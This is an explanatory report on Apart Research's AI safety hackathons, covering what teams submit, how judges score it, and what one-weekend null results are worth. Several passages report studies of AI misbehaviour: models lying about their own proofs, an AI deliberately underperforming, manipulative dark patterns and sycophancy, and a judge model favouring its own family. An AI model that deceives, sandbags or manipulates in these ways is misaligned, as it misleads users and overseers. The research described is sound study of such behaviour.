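# Required reports and negative results at Apart Research's AI safety hackathons

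## What a hackathon team must submit

Apart Research is a non-profit that works on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Since 2022 it has run research hackathons, where small teams choose a question, carry out a project and submit it for judging. The events are open and usually last a weekend. Apart also calls them sprints, and ran the early ones under the name Alignment Jam. Topics have ranged from the inner workings of neural networks to risks to democracy and the screening of DNA orders.

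Apart's staff have described the purpose of its hackathons in two ways. *Apart Research*, a 2024 wiki entry by Kran, habryka and Hoelscher-Obermaier on LessWrong (a moderated forum where AI safety researchers post much of their work), calls Apart "an AI safety research lab" and describes its sprints as events for "research experimentation". In a November 2025 funding appeal, Apart presented the hackathons chiefly as a way to find talent. The strongest teams go on to the Studio, a programme of four to six weeks for turning a project into a research proposal, and some continue to the Fellowship, which lasts several months and aims at a paper. Apart selects people on what they produce, so it needs each team to submit something a reviewer can read. That submission should meet a higher standard as research, which should be worth a stranger's time, than as a work sample, which only has to show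 what the team could do in a weekend.

A team submits a written report, usually a PDF, at the end of the hackathon. A null result occurs when an experiment does not detect the effect the team was looking for. Negative results include null results, as well as methods that failed to beat a baseline and ideas that did not work. After the weekend, a team can post its report on LessWrong or upload it to arXiv, a moderated server for papers that does not require peer review.

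### From Friday to Sunday

The Interpretability Hackathon of November 2022 was a weekend event on how to find out what happens inside a neural network. Teams could meet in London, Aarhus or Tallinn, or work online. The event was scheduled to open at 6 p.m. Central European Time on Friday with an introduction and an expert talk, after which people would form teams of one to six and start work at 7:30 p.m. Submissions were due at 2 p.m. on Sunday, four hours before the award ceremony, which left the judges that time to assess them. Participants didn't have to stay for the whole weekend. At the previous hackathon, participants had worked 17 hours on average, and one person who was at a retreat on the same days still won a prize.

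Later events gave the judges more time. Submissions for the AI x Democracy Hackathon of May 2024, announced in *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, closed at 4 a.m. on Monday in central Europe, which was Sunday evening in California. Reviewers started then, and the teams gave short talks at the ceremony on Wednesday.

Apart gives teams starter code, as Esben Kran, its former chief executive, explained in a comment on *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective*, a post by Yixiong, who co-directed an AI safety student group at Georgia Tech. Ideally, a participant can copy the code, type two commands and have something fit to submit, so that small changes make an original project. Kran had rarely, if ever, seen a team submit the unchanged starter code as its own work. Apart also tried several ways of finding teams for people who came alone, and matching them by research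 idea worked better than matching them by background.

Kran was also firm that a hackathon should last a weekend. If it runs longer, people who have to work on weekdays stay away because they assume someone with more free time will win. In Kran's experience, people also spend less time on a project when they have three weeks than when they have two days. One day is too short for original work. Kran said teams often have no working code and no settled idea on Sunday morning, then submit a winning project that evening. Kran gave no figures for any of this, but Yixiong replied that it matched the Georgia Tech group's experience. If Kran is right about Sunday mornings, a fair number of reports describe results that were a few hours old when the team wrote them up.

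In June 2026 Apart ran its Global South AI Safety Hackathon at 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, by the site's organiser, Jose Gelves, reports that 24 people were still working on Sunday, about 15 presented at a showcase at eight that evening, and 12 stayed until five in the morning to finish their submissions.

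Some participants also misunderstand what they have to submit. AI Safety México, which ran two sites at the same event, held a three-hour rehearsal on the first day and found that many people expected to ship a product. Mentors then had time to steer them towards a research question.

### The template and a finished report

Kran argues for a clear template that tells participants everything they need to know about a good submission, because they spend most of the weekend working in that document.

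The template that Alignment Jam (2023) gave out for a hackathon on AI governance in March 2023 is very short. It contains:

- a title and the authors' names;
- an introductory paragraph that gives readers and judges a quick overview;
- a line naming the case that the team chose to work on;
- two empty headings with filler text;
- acknowledgements.

Teams could adapt the template as they liked, though the organisers added that a standard layout helps the judges. The template has no fixed place for methods, results or limitations, so a team could leave out a failed experiment and still follow it.

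By late 2025 reports looked much more like conference papers. Barbero Castejon and Vecina Tebar (2025) submitted *Actions speak louder than words*, a study of how AI models use software tools after someone has tampered with their safeguards. The report has an abstract, keywords, an introduction, methods, results, a discussion and conclusion with a subsection on limitations, references, and an appendix that opens with security considerations. The main text fills six of the fifteen pages. Apart's name appears under the authors' names and in the footer of each page, so the layout is probably Apart's, but one report is not enough to tell which of these sections were required.

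Apart's submission requirements have changed from event to event. In November 2022 it asked for a PDF summarising the findings and discussing them in the context of AI safety. At a pilot event on AI safety start-ups, which Apart Research described in *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?*, teams wrote a four-page report covering the problem, why their solution would work, its main risks, and any experiments or demonstrations they had made, so an experiment was optional. For the biosecurity hackathon of April 2026, *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) defined a submission as "a short write-up plus code and data if applicable" and called the result a research MVP, after the start-up term "minimum viable product". Two months later, the Mexican mentors had to correct a similar way of thinking.

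The Global South hackathon returned to a set length of four to eight pages. Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, the event page for the Bengaluru site, specified a PDF on the team's "approach, results, and implications". A project could be a tool, an evaluation, a policy analysis or another research contribution. All these versions require a written submission, but whether a team must also measure something depends on the event and the project.

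### What "mandatory" means

A team must submit a report for the judges to consider its project, but people can take part without submitting one. Many sign up, attend the talks, try an idea and go home. Of the 33 people who came to the Bogotá site on the Friday, 25 submitted a report. The start-up event drew 101 sign-ups and 11 final entries, though an entry may have several authors.

The rule does not extend to LessWrong or arXiv either. In its calls for the hackathons of November 2022, January 2023, May 2024 and June 2026, Apart asked teams to send their work to the organisers and did not mention posting it on either site. Apart asks only some teams for something like a public post, and only after the hackathon. According to Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*, teams invited after a hackathon that want to enter the Studio have about two weeks to turn their submission into "a polished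 blogpost or artifact", which they submit through a form.

Apart normally publishes the reports on its website. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* is a copy of one project page, from a policy sprint in June 2025. The author, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, looked for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence for 20 years. The page has a summary, a button to download the report, a one-sentence comment from a reviewer, and a ready-made citation. The citation describes the work as a "research submission to the research sprint hosted by Apart", so readers who see it in full can tell that the work came from a hackathon.

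A team can keep its submission off the website by asking for privacy, as two teams did at the start-up event, where Apart hoped that their ideas would become companies. Apart can also hold material back. It applies a Responsible Disclosure Policy to all its events and planned a stricter procedure for biosecurity. Before the April 2026 event, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues wrote that reviewers would check each submission for information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm, before anything went public. Apart would restrict the release of code or data that would make misuse easier. The organisers had also ruled out any track in which teams would directly stress-test biosafety measures.

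### How the judges score it

At the January 2023 hackathon, Alignment Jam (2023) had everyone who submitted a project rate the other projects from one to five stars, and the judges considered those ratings when picking four winners. The start-up event used a statistical model that corrected for individual reviewers' bias. Apart recruited more than 40 judges from biosecurity and AI safety organisations for April 2026. Prizes have grown from a top award of up to $1,000 in 2022 to a total of $6,000 at the biosecurity event.

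The criteria have changed more than the procedure.

| Event | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability, January 2023 | ML safety, mechanistic interpretability, novelty, generality, reproducibility |
| Agent security | Agent safety, AI safety, methodology |
| Biosecurity, April 2026 | Novelty, impact, rigor, clarity of presentation |

In 2023 the "ML safety" criterion covered how well a team argued that its result helps people understand or align neural networks. Novelty meant that the result was both new and surprising, which can be hard to achieve with a null result. Teams scored better on generality if they tested a hypothesis on more than one or two prompts. A team could earn a high mark for reproducibility with a well-documented code repository that reran every experiment.

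At the Agent Security Hackathon, whose criteria Kran quoted in the same comment, the methodology criterion included the questions about generality and code. Judges there also considered whether a project, if fully carried out, would make a world with superintelligence even marginally safer. The 2026 list no longer names reproducibility, though a judge could count it under rigor. It now lists clarity of presentation as a separate criterion.

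One of the start-up entries was ÆLIGN, a tool for coordinating several AI agents safely. A reviewer thought the report undersold the idea and the demonstration represented it better. The project received an honourable mention.

### How many reports there are

In November 2025 Apart Research counted 485 reports from 45 hackathons with more than 5,000 participants. That is more than ten participants per report, although the announcements of 2022 to 2024 capped teams at five or six. Most participants therefore cannot have written a report, unless many of them came to several events. Apart may be counting everyone who signed up, since the start-up event had about nine sign-ups per entry. The ratio is much lower where organisers counted the people in the room. In Bogotá, 25 people submitted 11 projects, and in Mexico, 65 attended and submitted 19.

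The count of 485 reports was probably out of date when Apart published it, since Apart had already given the same number alongside lower participant totals. The number of hackathons also looks out of date. By early 2026, Apart's Meetup page advertised 55 events and more than 6,000 participants. If the earlier number had been current, Apart would have had to run ten more hackathons in about two months, which is hard to believe because it ran only five between June and November 2025. The newest totals, more than 55 events and more than 7,000 participants, come from *AIxBio Hackathon*, an April 2026 post by Kamil Alaa, Apart's head of operations. Neither update includes a count of reports.

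Teams had submitted at least 771 reports by the summer of 2026. This total combines the 485 with 70 projects from a January 2026 hackathon on AI manipulation, which drew more than 500 participants from 26 countries, and 216 from the Global South hackathon in June. The true figure must be higher, because the total leaves out the biosecurity event, for which Apart expected more than 100 teams, and probably also a November 2025 hackathon with over 1,000 participants, then the largest Apart had held.

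## What a negative result from one weekend is worth

Researchers call four different outcomes negative. One is a well-tested null, where the experiment would probably have found the effect if it existed. A reader can then be less confident that the effect exists, and perhaps drop a plan to look for it.

When a method fails to beat a baseline (the existing or simpler method it competes with), a reader learns that it did not help on those tasks with that much tuning. That may be enough reason to try something else first, but it doesn't show that the method cannot work, especially when the team had only a weekend to tune it.

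An experiment can also be too small to settle the question either way. Its result should then barely change the reader's view, though the set-up and raw data may save the next team some work.

If the code never worked, nobody has tested the hypothesis. A reader can still learn where the team got stuck, which helps anyone who plans to use the same tools.

*rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI research agents judge early-stage research, counts a run against a hypothesis only if the team actually applied the change it was testing, the measurement was not stuck at its floor or ceiling, and the result rules out any effect large enough to matter. If a prerequisite failed, or if the uncertainty leaves room for both no effect and an important one, the run is inconclusive. By this standard, small experiments and broken code both give inconclusive results, which a team should not present as evidence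 that an effect is absent.

A team may not notice that its test could not have found an effect. At the interpretability hackathon of November 2022, Alex Foote built one of the winning projects, a tool that shortened and altered a text to find out which words activate a given neuron in a language model. In a comment published in *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, the judge Neel Nanda pointed out that in this type of model a neuron's activation at one word depends only on that word and the words before it, so changing later words cannot affect it. Anyone who tested whether later words matter would find no effect at all, however many trials they ran, and would learn nothing about the neuron.

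### How far a null should change a reader's mind

In a made-up example, one prompt makes a model behave badly 40% of the time and another 50% of the time. A team that doesn't know these rates tries each prompt 100 times and tests for a difference at the 5% level, accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists. The result is significant only if the observed rates differ by at least about 14 percentage points. The true difference is 10 points, so the team will usually fail to detect it.

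Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Here it is about 30%, so the team gets a null about 70% of the time although the effect exists. If there were no effect, it would get a null 95% of the time. A reader who started with even odds between a 10-point gap and no gap should now calculate:

probability of an effect = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 42%

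The null result lowers this reader's probability that the effect is real from 50% to 42%. With about 385 trials per prompt, power rises to 80%, so a real effect would produce a null only 20% of the time. A null would then lower the probability from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%, which could reasonably change someone's plans.

A significant difference in the 100-trial version would have raised the probability to about 86%. Small experiments are therefore much more informative when they find an effect, so readers have good reason to pay more attention to those that do. But the observed gap has to reach 14 points to be significant, so every significant result in the expected direction overstates the true gap of 10. If only teams with significant results publish, readers will overestimate the effect.

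An uncertainty interval is useful even to a reader with no starting odds in mind. If both prompts produced the bad behaviour 45% of the time, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −14 to +14 percentage points with 100 trials per prompt and from about −7 to +7 with 385, so only the larger experiment would rule out a 10-point difference.

Running a short prompt another 570 times is often cheap, so many teams could fix this problem before Sunday evening. Adding trials is harder with slow AI agents or human participants. If four teams use the same prompts, model and scoring and publish their counts, a reader can also combine the results into 400 trials per prompt. More trials won't show whether other prompts would give the same result.

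For a null to be usable, then, the report has to give:

- the effect the team looked for and the smallest size that would matter;
- the model version, the prompts and the scoring method;
- the number of trials and the raw counts for each condition;
- the estimated difference with its uncertainty interval;
- evidence that the experiment could have detected an effect;
- the other variations the team tried, with the code.

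A positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist and the experiment should find it, usually supplies the fifth item. One project from Apart Research's December 2022 AI testing hackathon needed something similar. The team proposed a benchmark that measures how much a model deteriorates when trained on wrong answers. A reader of the hackathon results objected that a model that always answers "42" would get the top score because it cannot learn anything, and suggested also training each model on correct data and comparing how much it learned in each case.

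A hackathon team without a positive control can at least say so in its report, and two sentences are enough. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) reports a null result for one of its hypotheses. It rules out two technical faults that could have caused the null, then states that the experiment had no positive control, so the smallest effect it could have detected is unknown.

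### Null and mixed results from real hackathons

At the AI testing hackathon, Chipping, Harding, Mannering and Selvaraj looked for inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones. They tested GPT-3 on counting letters in a string, reasoning from several connected premises, and solving simple equations. According to Apart Research's summary, they found inverse scaling on one task and U-shaped scaling on another, meaning that performance fell as model size increased and then recovered. The summary gives no scores or sample sizes, so readers can't tell whether the third task was tested thoroughly enough for a null result to be informative.

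The judges, Haydn Belfield and Esben Kran, counted two good examples of inverse scaling and thought that the third task "might end up working with a bit of a reframing". That is a natural suggestion for a pilot study, but it risks producing a false positive. A team that tries five independent reframings of a task with no real effect, testing each at the 5% level, has about a 23% chance of at least one false positive, so it would need to report all five.

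Abstracts on Apart Research's research page give more detail about two projects from May 2026. *Does Oracle Quality Matter?* was about code in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification. When a proof fails, an AI model usually gets the verifier's error message and tries again. The team added feedback from a second model of the same strength, which invented counterexamples.

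On 50 tasks, the extra feedback did not change the pass rate. The share of tasks solved within two attempts rose from 66% to 72%, a gain of three tasks. Of the 42 tasks solved both with and without the feedback, nine were solved faster with it and six slower. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 60% of the time, so the abstract's statement that the feedback "improves early convergence" is too strong. The pass rate had little room to rise, because the system solved at least 42 of the 50 tasks without the feedback. After a stronger model solved one more task by pointing out a missing step in the proof, the team concluded that the quality of the feedback matters more than having it at all. That result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but one task can't support such a general conclusion.

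*Hollow Proofs* tested whether AI models lie about their own work. A verifier checked whether each proof was valid and whether it used a forbidden shortcut, and the team compared these findings with what the model reported. In a pilot with two versions of DeepSeek-V4, both models reported their results honestly under deadline pressure. The team also showed that both knew how to cheat, so inability doesn't explain the negative result. The benchmark does not label a model dishonest when the model's beliefs about its own proof are too unreliable.

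This is a more careful null result than most, and the team called it a feasibility pilot. But the abstract does not give the number of trials, which matters a lot for rare behaviour. The team released 121 tasks. If a model attempted each task once and never lied, its true rate of lying could still be as high as about 2.5%.

The same page has an example of code that only partly worked. The CwicSpec team wanted to infer specifications for C functions by running them on many inputs and looking for patterns, but reported that its prototype did not narrow the search enough. That report is of some use to the next person who tries the idea, and would be more useful if it included the search size at which the program stalled.

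### What Apart and its judges have said

Apart's staff, mentors and judges appear to have made no public statement explicitly encouraging teams to submit or publish null results. The event pages, the 2023 template and the judging criteria neither invite nor exclude them. Apart does publish some. Of the nine projects on its research page dated 25 May 2026, *Does Oracle Quality Matter?*, *Hollow Proofs* and CwicSpec reported a null result, a mixed result or a prototype that fell short.

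Apart Research's instructions for the blog post that teams write to enter the Studio partly suit a negative result. Apart Research asks for uncertainty analysis, more samples, limitations and open questions, which a small null result needs. It also warns teams that they will probably take on too much if they try to improve their methods. But it asks "How does your intervention solve that problem", and a team whose intervention failed has no good answer to that.

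The judges come closest to encouragement when a team finds a fault in someone else's method. At the interpretability hackathon, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Hölscher examined ROME, a technique for changing single facts in a language model. After they edited the model to place the Louvre in Rome, it also completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The standard measure of side effects had missed this. Nanda praised the project in *Results from the interpretability hackathon* and wanted to see it written up publicly.

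Another winning project there included something close to a null result. Earlier research had shown that when certain components of a language model are disabled, backup components take over their work. Sato, Mukobi and Govil disabled the components in different ways and found that the backups responded similarly each time. Nanda was most excited by their other finding, that the backups have backups. He also gave "strong points for an original and promising idea" to a project on the game Connect Four that did not seem to have made much progress. His comment shows that a judge may forgive thin results in a good project, but it is weaker evidence about how a judge would treat an openly reported failure, because the Connect Four team had reported success.

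At the AI x Democracy Hackathon in May 2024, Kran suggested that a winning team report a non-significant result. The team had used AI to write fake public comments to US government agencies, and 38 people had trouble telling them from real ones. Kran proposed a statistical model to show that people's judgements did not depend significantly on whether a comment was real or fake. This null result would be the team's main finding, since it would support the claim that the fakes are convincing. But it would need a narrow confidence interval, because a small survey can also give a null result when people do have some ability to spot fakes.

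Under the criteria of April 2026, a null result could score as well as any other on rigor and clarity, and it could earn marks for novelty if the question was new. Scoring well on impact is harder, because a null result matters most when many people expected the effect or were about to rely on it. A careful test of a popular safety method could therefore do well even if the method failed, but a failed test of an unknown idea probably would not. According to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, only 13 of 216 submissions received a prize or honourable mention. A team that wants to win therefore has a reason to put its most positive finding first.

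### The general case for publishing

In 2024 the publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers in 166 countries about null results. In *The benefits of sharing null results*, it reported that 85% thought sharing them was important. Of those who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some form and 30% had submitted them to a journal. Among 1,228 researchers whose latest paper on null results had been accepted by a journal, 28% said that publishing it had prevented unnecessary duplication.

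Thirteen percent of all respondents had cancelled planned research because someone else's null result made it redundant, and 27% had changed their plans. One American medical researcher would have saved more than two years by knowing earlier that a widely used method did not work. Only two journal articles had mentioned this, both briefly.

These are researchers' own accounts, and Springer Nature acknowledges that people who care about null results may have been more likely to answer. Most of the projects also presumably took far longer than a weekend. A null result from a two-day experiment may save the next team only two days, unless that team was planning something bigger. But hackathon teams may be especially likely to repeat each other's work, because they often start from the same suggestions. For the January 2023 event, Alignment Jam pointed participants to Nanda's list of more than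 200 research ideas. A short note on which of them had already failed, and how, would have been useful to later teams.

In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that machine learning needs negative results more than most fields do. Papers in the field tend to succeed by beating earlier methods on a benchmark, although the gain may be smaller than the noise in the measurement. Researchers who fail to beat earlier methods often leave the work unpublished, so others spend time and computing power on the same idea. Karl and colleagues also point out that failures of established methods have led to major advances. For example, in 1994 researchers described how the training signal fades in recurrent neural networks, and three years later others designed the long short-term memory network to fix the problem.

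Negative results can mislead, because a new method may fail through poor tuning, an unsuitable test or a bug. Karl and colleagues reply that careless work can produce false successes too, and that reviewers should reject both. They accept that papers reporting an improvement are likely to have more impact on average, and they do not want negative results to become the majority. They think a paper on a failed new method should report a result that was not obvious in advance and analyse why it happened. They consider well-written, usable code even more important for a failure than for a success, because readers need to be able to rule out a bug.

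This reply depends on good peer review, and a hackathon report gets much less of it. Few teams can find out over a weekend why their method failed, so most negative hackathon reports would not meet the standard that Karl and colleagues set for a paper. Another of their proposals fits hackathons better. They suggest that winners of machine learning competitions describe what they tried before the winning solution, since their publication is already guaranteed. Apart could ask its winners to add a page on this after the prizes are announced, when admitting a failed attempt can no longer count against them with the judges.

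## What participants gain, and what becomes of the reports

The case for requiring a report is that a team learns more from a weekend of research if it has to write it up. To explain the project to a stranger, the team has to state its question, describe what it did and admit what the result leaves open. In doing so, people often discover that they can't say exactly what they measured. They may also find, when looking for related work, that someone has already done the experiment.

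Some teams write a blog post after the weekend. In its instructions for the post, Apart Research calls it "a valuable exercise" to go back over what the team worked on, why it seemed interesting and how to build on it. Apart adds that other researchers can use the ideas, the authors can show the post as an example of their skills, and Apart can see how well they write.

Writing a report mainly teaches the person who writes it, though, and teams divide the work. *Seemingly Human* (Park, Lu and Kran, 2024), a report on manipulative behaviour in ChatGPT, states that Park programmed and ran the experiments, Lu helped define the project, and Kran, a co-founder of Apart, wrote the report and reviewed the literature. A team presumably also learns less if a language model drafts its report.

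### What the judges write back

A report also gives judges something specific to comment on. At the AI x Democracy Hackathon in May 2024, Reynoso, Enclonar and Villasis won a prize for testing "unlearning", a way of training a model to forget hazardous knowledge. The judge Nina Rimsky suggested similar experiments on other unlearning techniques. Simon Lermen thought the results supported the team's claim, but suggested that the wording could be clearer where the report said "fine-tuning" and seemed to mean the unlearning step. He probably would not have made that comment if the team had only given a demonstration.

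Another winner, Mayowa Osibodu, built a tool that finds misinformation in a text and then writes either a helpful reply or a malicious one. Kran said the obvious next step was to measure how accurate the tool's comments were, and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier wanted to know how much the tool would affect what people post.

The feedback is short and mostly praise. Kran suggested that the team that had forged public comments show the spread of its data, then added a note that the standard errors were already in the appendix. The published feedback covers only the four winners out of 23 entries, so it is a poor guide to the feedback a weak report gets.

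### From the weekend to a paper

According to Apart Research's fellowship page, *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, Apart usually invites the top 5–20% of projects to the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants go on to the Fellowship. If both rates apply to whole teams, 2–8% of projects reach the Fellowship. There is no separate application, so whether a team gets any further help depends largely on its report.

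An invited team then has about two weeks to write its blog post. Apart asks the team for more samples, uncertainty analysis, limitations and open questions. It also asks the team to find the most similar existing work and explain how its own work differs and why nobody has done it before. The team should also suggest next steps, remove jargon and improve the plots and tables.

Apart comments on the draft and tells the team whether it has a place in the Studio. The team then makes final edits and publishes the post, with no obligation to continue.

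Those who continue spend about four weeks on a research proposal, which may also serve as a funding application. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* describes this stage as self-driven, with staff available for feedback on request. Participants also fill in a weekly form about how many hours they worked, what held them up and the most valuable thing they learned.

The Fellowship lasts another 12 to 24 weeks and takes at least ten hours a week. Apart pays for computing and helps with travel but normally offers no stipend, so some people can't take part even if their report is good.

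After the January 2026 hackathon on AI manipulation, Apart also invited participants with the top projects to present posters at a workshop in Paris the following month, according to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues.

### A neuron for "an"

Apart introduced the Studio only in late 2024, so the best-documented project to grow out of a hackathon took a less formal path. At the mechanistic interpretability hackathon of January 2023, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo asked how a language model chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the next word, but the model writes one word at a time. The abstract of their submission, *We Discovered An Neuron*, reports that a single neuron in GPT-2 Large is largely responsible for predicting "an".

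They found it by activation patching. They gave the model a sentence about picking fruit from an apple tree, which led it to predict "an", and recorded the activity of its neurons. Then they changed "apple" to "lemon", so that it predicted "a", and restored the recorded activity one neuron at a time. Restoring one neuron recovered 50% of the difference between the two predictions, while restoring its entire layer recovered 49%.

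That result came from one pair of sentences. For the expanded blog post, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023), Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million words and word fragments from varied sources, and found that it predicted "an" more often when the neuron was more active. They also searched for neurons tied to other words. The post includes their failed first attempt, which turned up a neuron for "though" that also predicted "however". They then tightened the criteria, and the five best matches from the new search all held up. Some of this work may date from the weekend, because the abstract mentions "further evidence" without describing it.

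Readers of the published post asked questions that the judges might not have had time for. One couldn't interpret the scales on the graphs, so the team added an explanation. Another suspected that the team had tried many similar tasks and reported the one that worked. The team replied that "a" versus "an" was the first thing they had investigated. A third reader asked which parts of the model feed into such neurons.

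*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) took up much the same question a year later. Miller was not an author, but Barez had commented on the blog post. The paper examined attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words, in five models. One head, for example, activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as".

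Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then tested whether it could predict the head's activity on new text from the description alone. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5, so a typical description helped only a little. Switching off a head reduced the probability of the expected word more when the head was active, but the change was small. The paper includes baseline comparisons and a section on limitations, and its main claim is about only some attention heads.

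### From 500 conversations to DarkBench

*Seemingly Human* started a series of studies on dark patterns, designs that manipulate users against their intentions. Park and colleagues had an AI model label conversations for nine possible problems. One of these was that ChatGPT was deliberately performing below its ability to save its developer money, which nobody can tell from a transcript. The team acknowledged that "a few seem to be mis-annotated" but gave no error rate.

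*Benchmarking Dark Patterns in LLMs* (Nguyen, Kundu and Jawhar) replaced the conversations with questions designed to provoke the behaviour. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) expanded the question set and checked the labels against human judgement.

| Version | Material | Systems tested | Who labelled the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seemingly Human* | 500 shared conversations | ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | One AI model |
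| Nguyen and colleagues | 392 questions | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet | The same two models |
| *DarkBench* | 660 prompts | 14 models | Three AI models, compared with three people |

The human check was worth doing because one of the three labelling models agreed much less with the human annotators on sycophancy, meaning slight dishonesty that reinforces what a user already believes. Its Cohen's kappa there was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Overall, each model's kappa with the annotators was 0.70 to 0.75. Kran and colleagues also found signs that Gemini was lenient towards its own model family when it judged brand bias.

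On average, dark patterns appeared in 48% of the responses to prompts written to provoke them. The project had thus given up its original aim of measuring how often they occur in ordinary conversations. Kran and colleagues gave an oral presentation of the paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

Apart's co-founder co-wrote both the first report and the final paper, so *DarkBench* is weak evidence of what newcomers can do with a hackathon report. It is better evidence that a rough pilot can lead to a good study if people are willing to replace most of the pilot.

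### How many get that far

In November 2025 Apart Research gave these outcomes:

- 45 hackathon participants supported in the Studio since December 2024;
- 105 fellows;
- 22 peer-reviewed papers;
- 30 placements at more than 20 organisations.

That is about one paper for every 22 of the 485 reports, though some papers may not have begun as reports. Apart also runs fellowships with partner organisations, and some of these fellowships recruit people directly for projects the partner has already defined.

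The paper count was probably too low by November. Apart Research had already reported the same 22 papers and 105 fellows in a mid-2025 funding appeal, when it counted 40 people in the Studio and 26 placements. In November it also mentioned a paper newly accepted by the main NeurIPS conference, which should have brought the total to at least 23. The number of placements may also be too low, since Apart had tracked few of the participants at local sites.

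Apart intends most teams to stop after the weekend or the Studio, and calls this "a feature". It would rather spend its limited resources on the most promising people and projects than take everyone through the whole programme. By its own estimates, a hackathon for 300 people costs about $12,500, or $42 each, while support costs about $1,000 per person in the Studio and $5,000 in the Fellowship. With about four full-time staff, Apart could not have given thousands of participants months of supervision.

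### The evidence that people learn

Apart reported that at its 2022 language model hackathon, participants' estimates of the probability that they would work in alignment rose by an average of 12.5%. It did not say how many people answered, or whether the increase was relative (from 40% to 45%, for example) or in percentage points (from 40% to 52.5%). Fifteen people submitted projects, so the sample may have been tiny. The question was also about career plans, which can change after an enjoyable weekend even if someone has learned little about research.

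Most of the other evidence is testimonials and career outcomes. In Apart Research's *Finding Deception in Language Models*, Cam Tice, a recent biology graduate, described leading a research team for the first time and testing an idea in about 40 hours. Tice later founded Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation. Fedor Ryzhenkov, a researcher at Palisade Research, expected winning "to be a big thing on my resume". Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that Apart's Fellowship had saved 1.5 to 2 years of career progress. These benefits are real if the accounts are right, but we can't tell from them how much came from writing the report rather than from doing the project, meeting people or winning.

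The career figures are hard to interpret because the judges may select people who would have found jobs in AI safety anyway. In a made-up example, 1,000 people attend hackathons, and 20 of them would have found such jobs without Apart. If the judges are good at recognising ability, 15 of those 20 might end up in the Fellowship. Apart could then truthfully report 15 placements even if it had made no difference to anyone's career.

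Participants were often well prepared. According to Apart's fellowships page, they had a median of 4.3 years of professional experience, and 74% were working professionals. By Apart's account, Sami Jawhar, a co-author of *DarkBench*, joined METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, largely because of a hackathon project. Apart's mid-2025 appeal described a recruit, who must be Jawhar, as a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics. Someone with that background might well have found such a job without a hackathon.

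A comparison group would help, and Apart could build one from its scores for all 216 submissions to the Global South hackathon of June 2026. It could follow the teams just above and just below the cut-off for an invitation, which should have started out about equally able. Any large difference between the two groups a year later would probably be due to the Studio and Fellowship. Measuring what participants learn from writing a report would take a different test. Apart could, for example, randomly assign some teams to write a report and others to give a talk, then ask everyone to critique an unfamiliar study.

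Nobody outside Apart appears to have published such an evaluation. Research on hackathons in general is scattered across disciplines, and *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice* says researchers share few of their findings.

The closest thing to an outside account is *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, though Apart paid most of that site's costs. Most people who submitted a report there had never done AI safety research, and the site won four of the event's 13 awards. This is good evidence that beginners can produce a competitive report in a weekend, but it doesn't show how much they knew beforehand. The organiser quoted two participants' answers when Apart asked about the best part. Both chose working with other people, and one also mentioned discovering a new topic.

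In the same account, the organiser described not only the all-night finish but also exhausted participants insisting on presenting their work on Sunday evening, and took this as a sign that the event had worked. Eight of the 33 people who came on Friday did not submit a report. The organiser did not record their reasons, which may have been unrelated to the report requirement, since Sunday was also the day of a national election.

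### Legible outputs

Apart says the teams it drops still leave with research experience and "legible outputs", meaning work that a stranger can read and assess. For someone without a relevant degree or contacts, a public report can be a good substitute for credentials. But a busy reader can see at once whether a report looks complete, while checking the result may take hours. A team with one hour left on Sunday therefore has a reason to spend it on layout rather than another control experiment.

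*Seemingly Human* has a small example of the problem. Its reference list contains a systems biology textbook and four works on the inner workings of neural networks, but the text cites none of them. The list was probably left over from a template, and it makes the report look properly referenced at a glance.

The blog post instructions, by contrast, call for uncertainty analysis and an answer to "Why should others believe you". But only invited teams have to follow them, and Apart chooses those teams based on the weekend report. Judges who want to reward sound work therefore have to look for it at that stage, by opening the code or asking how the team tried to prove itself wrong.

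## Whether the reports flood LessWrong and arXiv

The main objection to requiring a report from every team is that someone has to spend time opening each team's code and looking for missing controls. At the Global South hackathon in June 2026, teams submitted 216 reports in one weekend, and career rewards gave each team a reason to make its report look finished. A language model can turn a page of notes into eight tidy pages within minutes, even if the experiment never worked.

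If a modest share of those teams post their reports, forum readers and moderators have to check work they never agreed to judge. Many of them will stop reading unknown authors, which hurts the careful newcomers the hackathons are supposed to find.

Nobody appears to have published this complaint about Apart specifically. The closest thing is a comment by Renan Araujo, who had run one of Apart's hackathons, on Manifund's 2023 funding page *Six-month support for a Program Manager*. Araujo wanted someone with a more technical background to evaluate the quality of the projects, but donated anyway and didn't think the projects were the main benefit.

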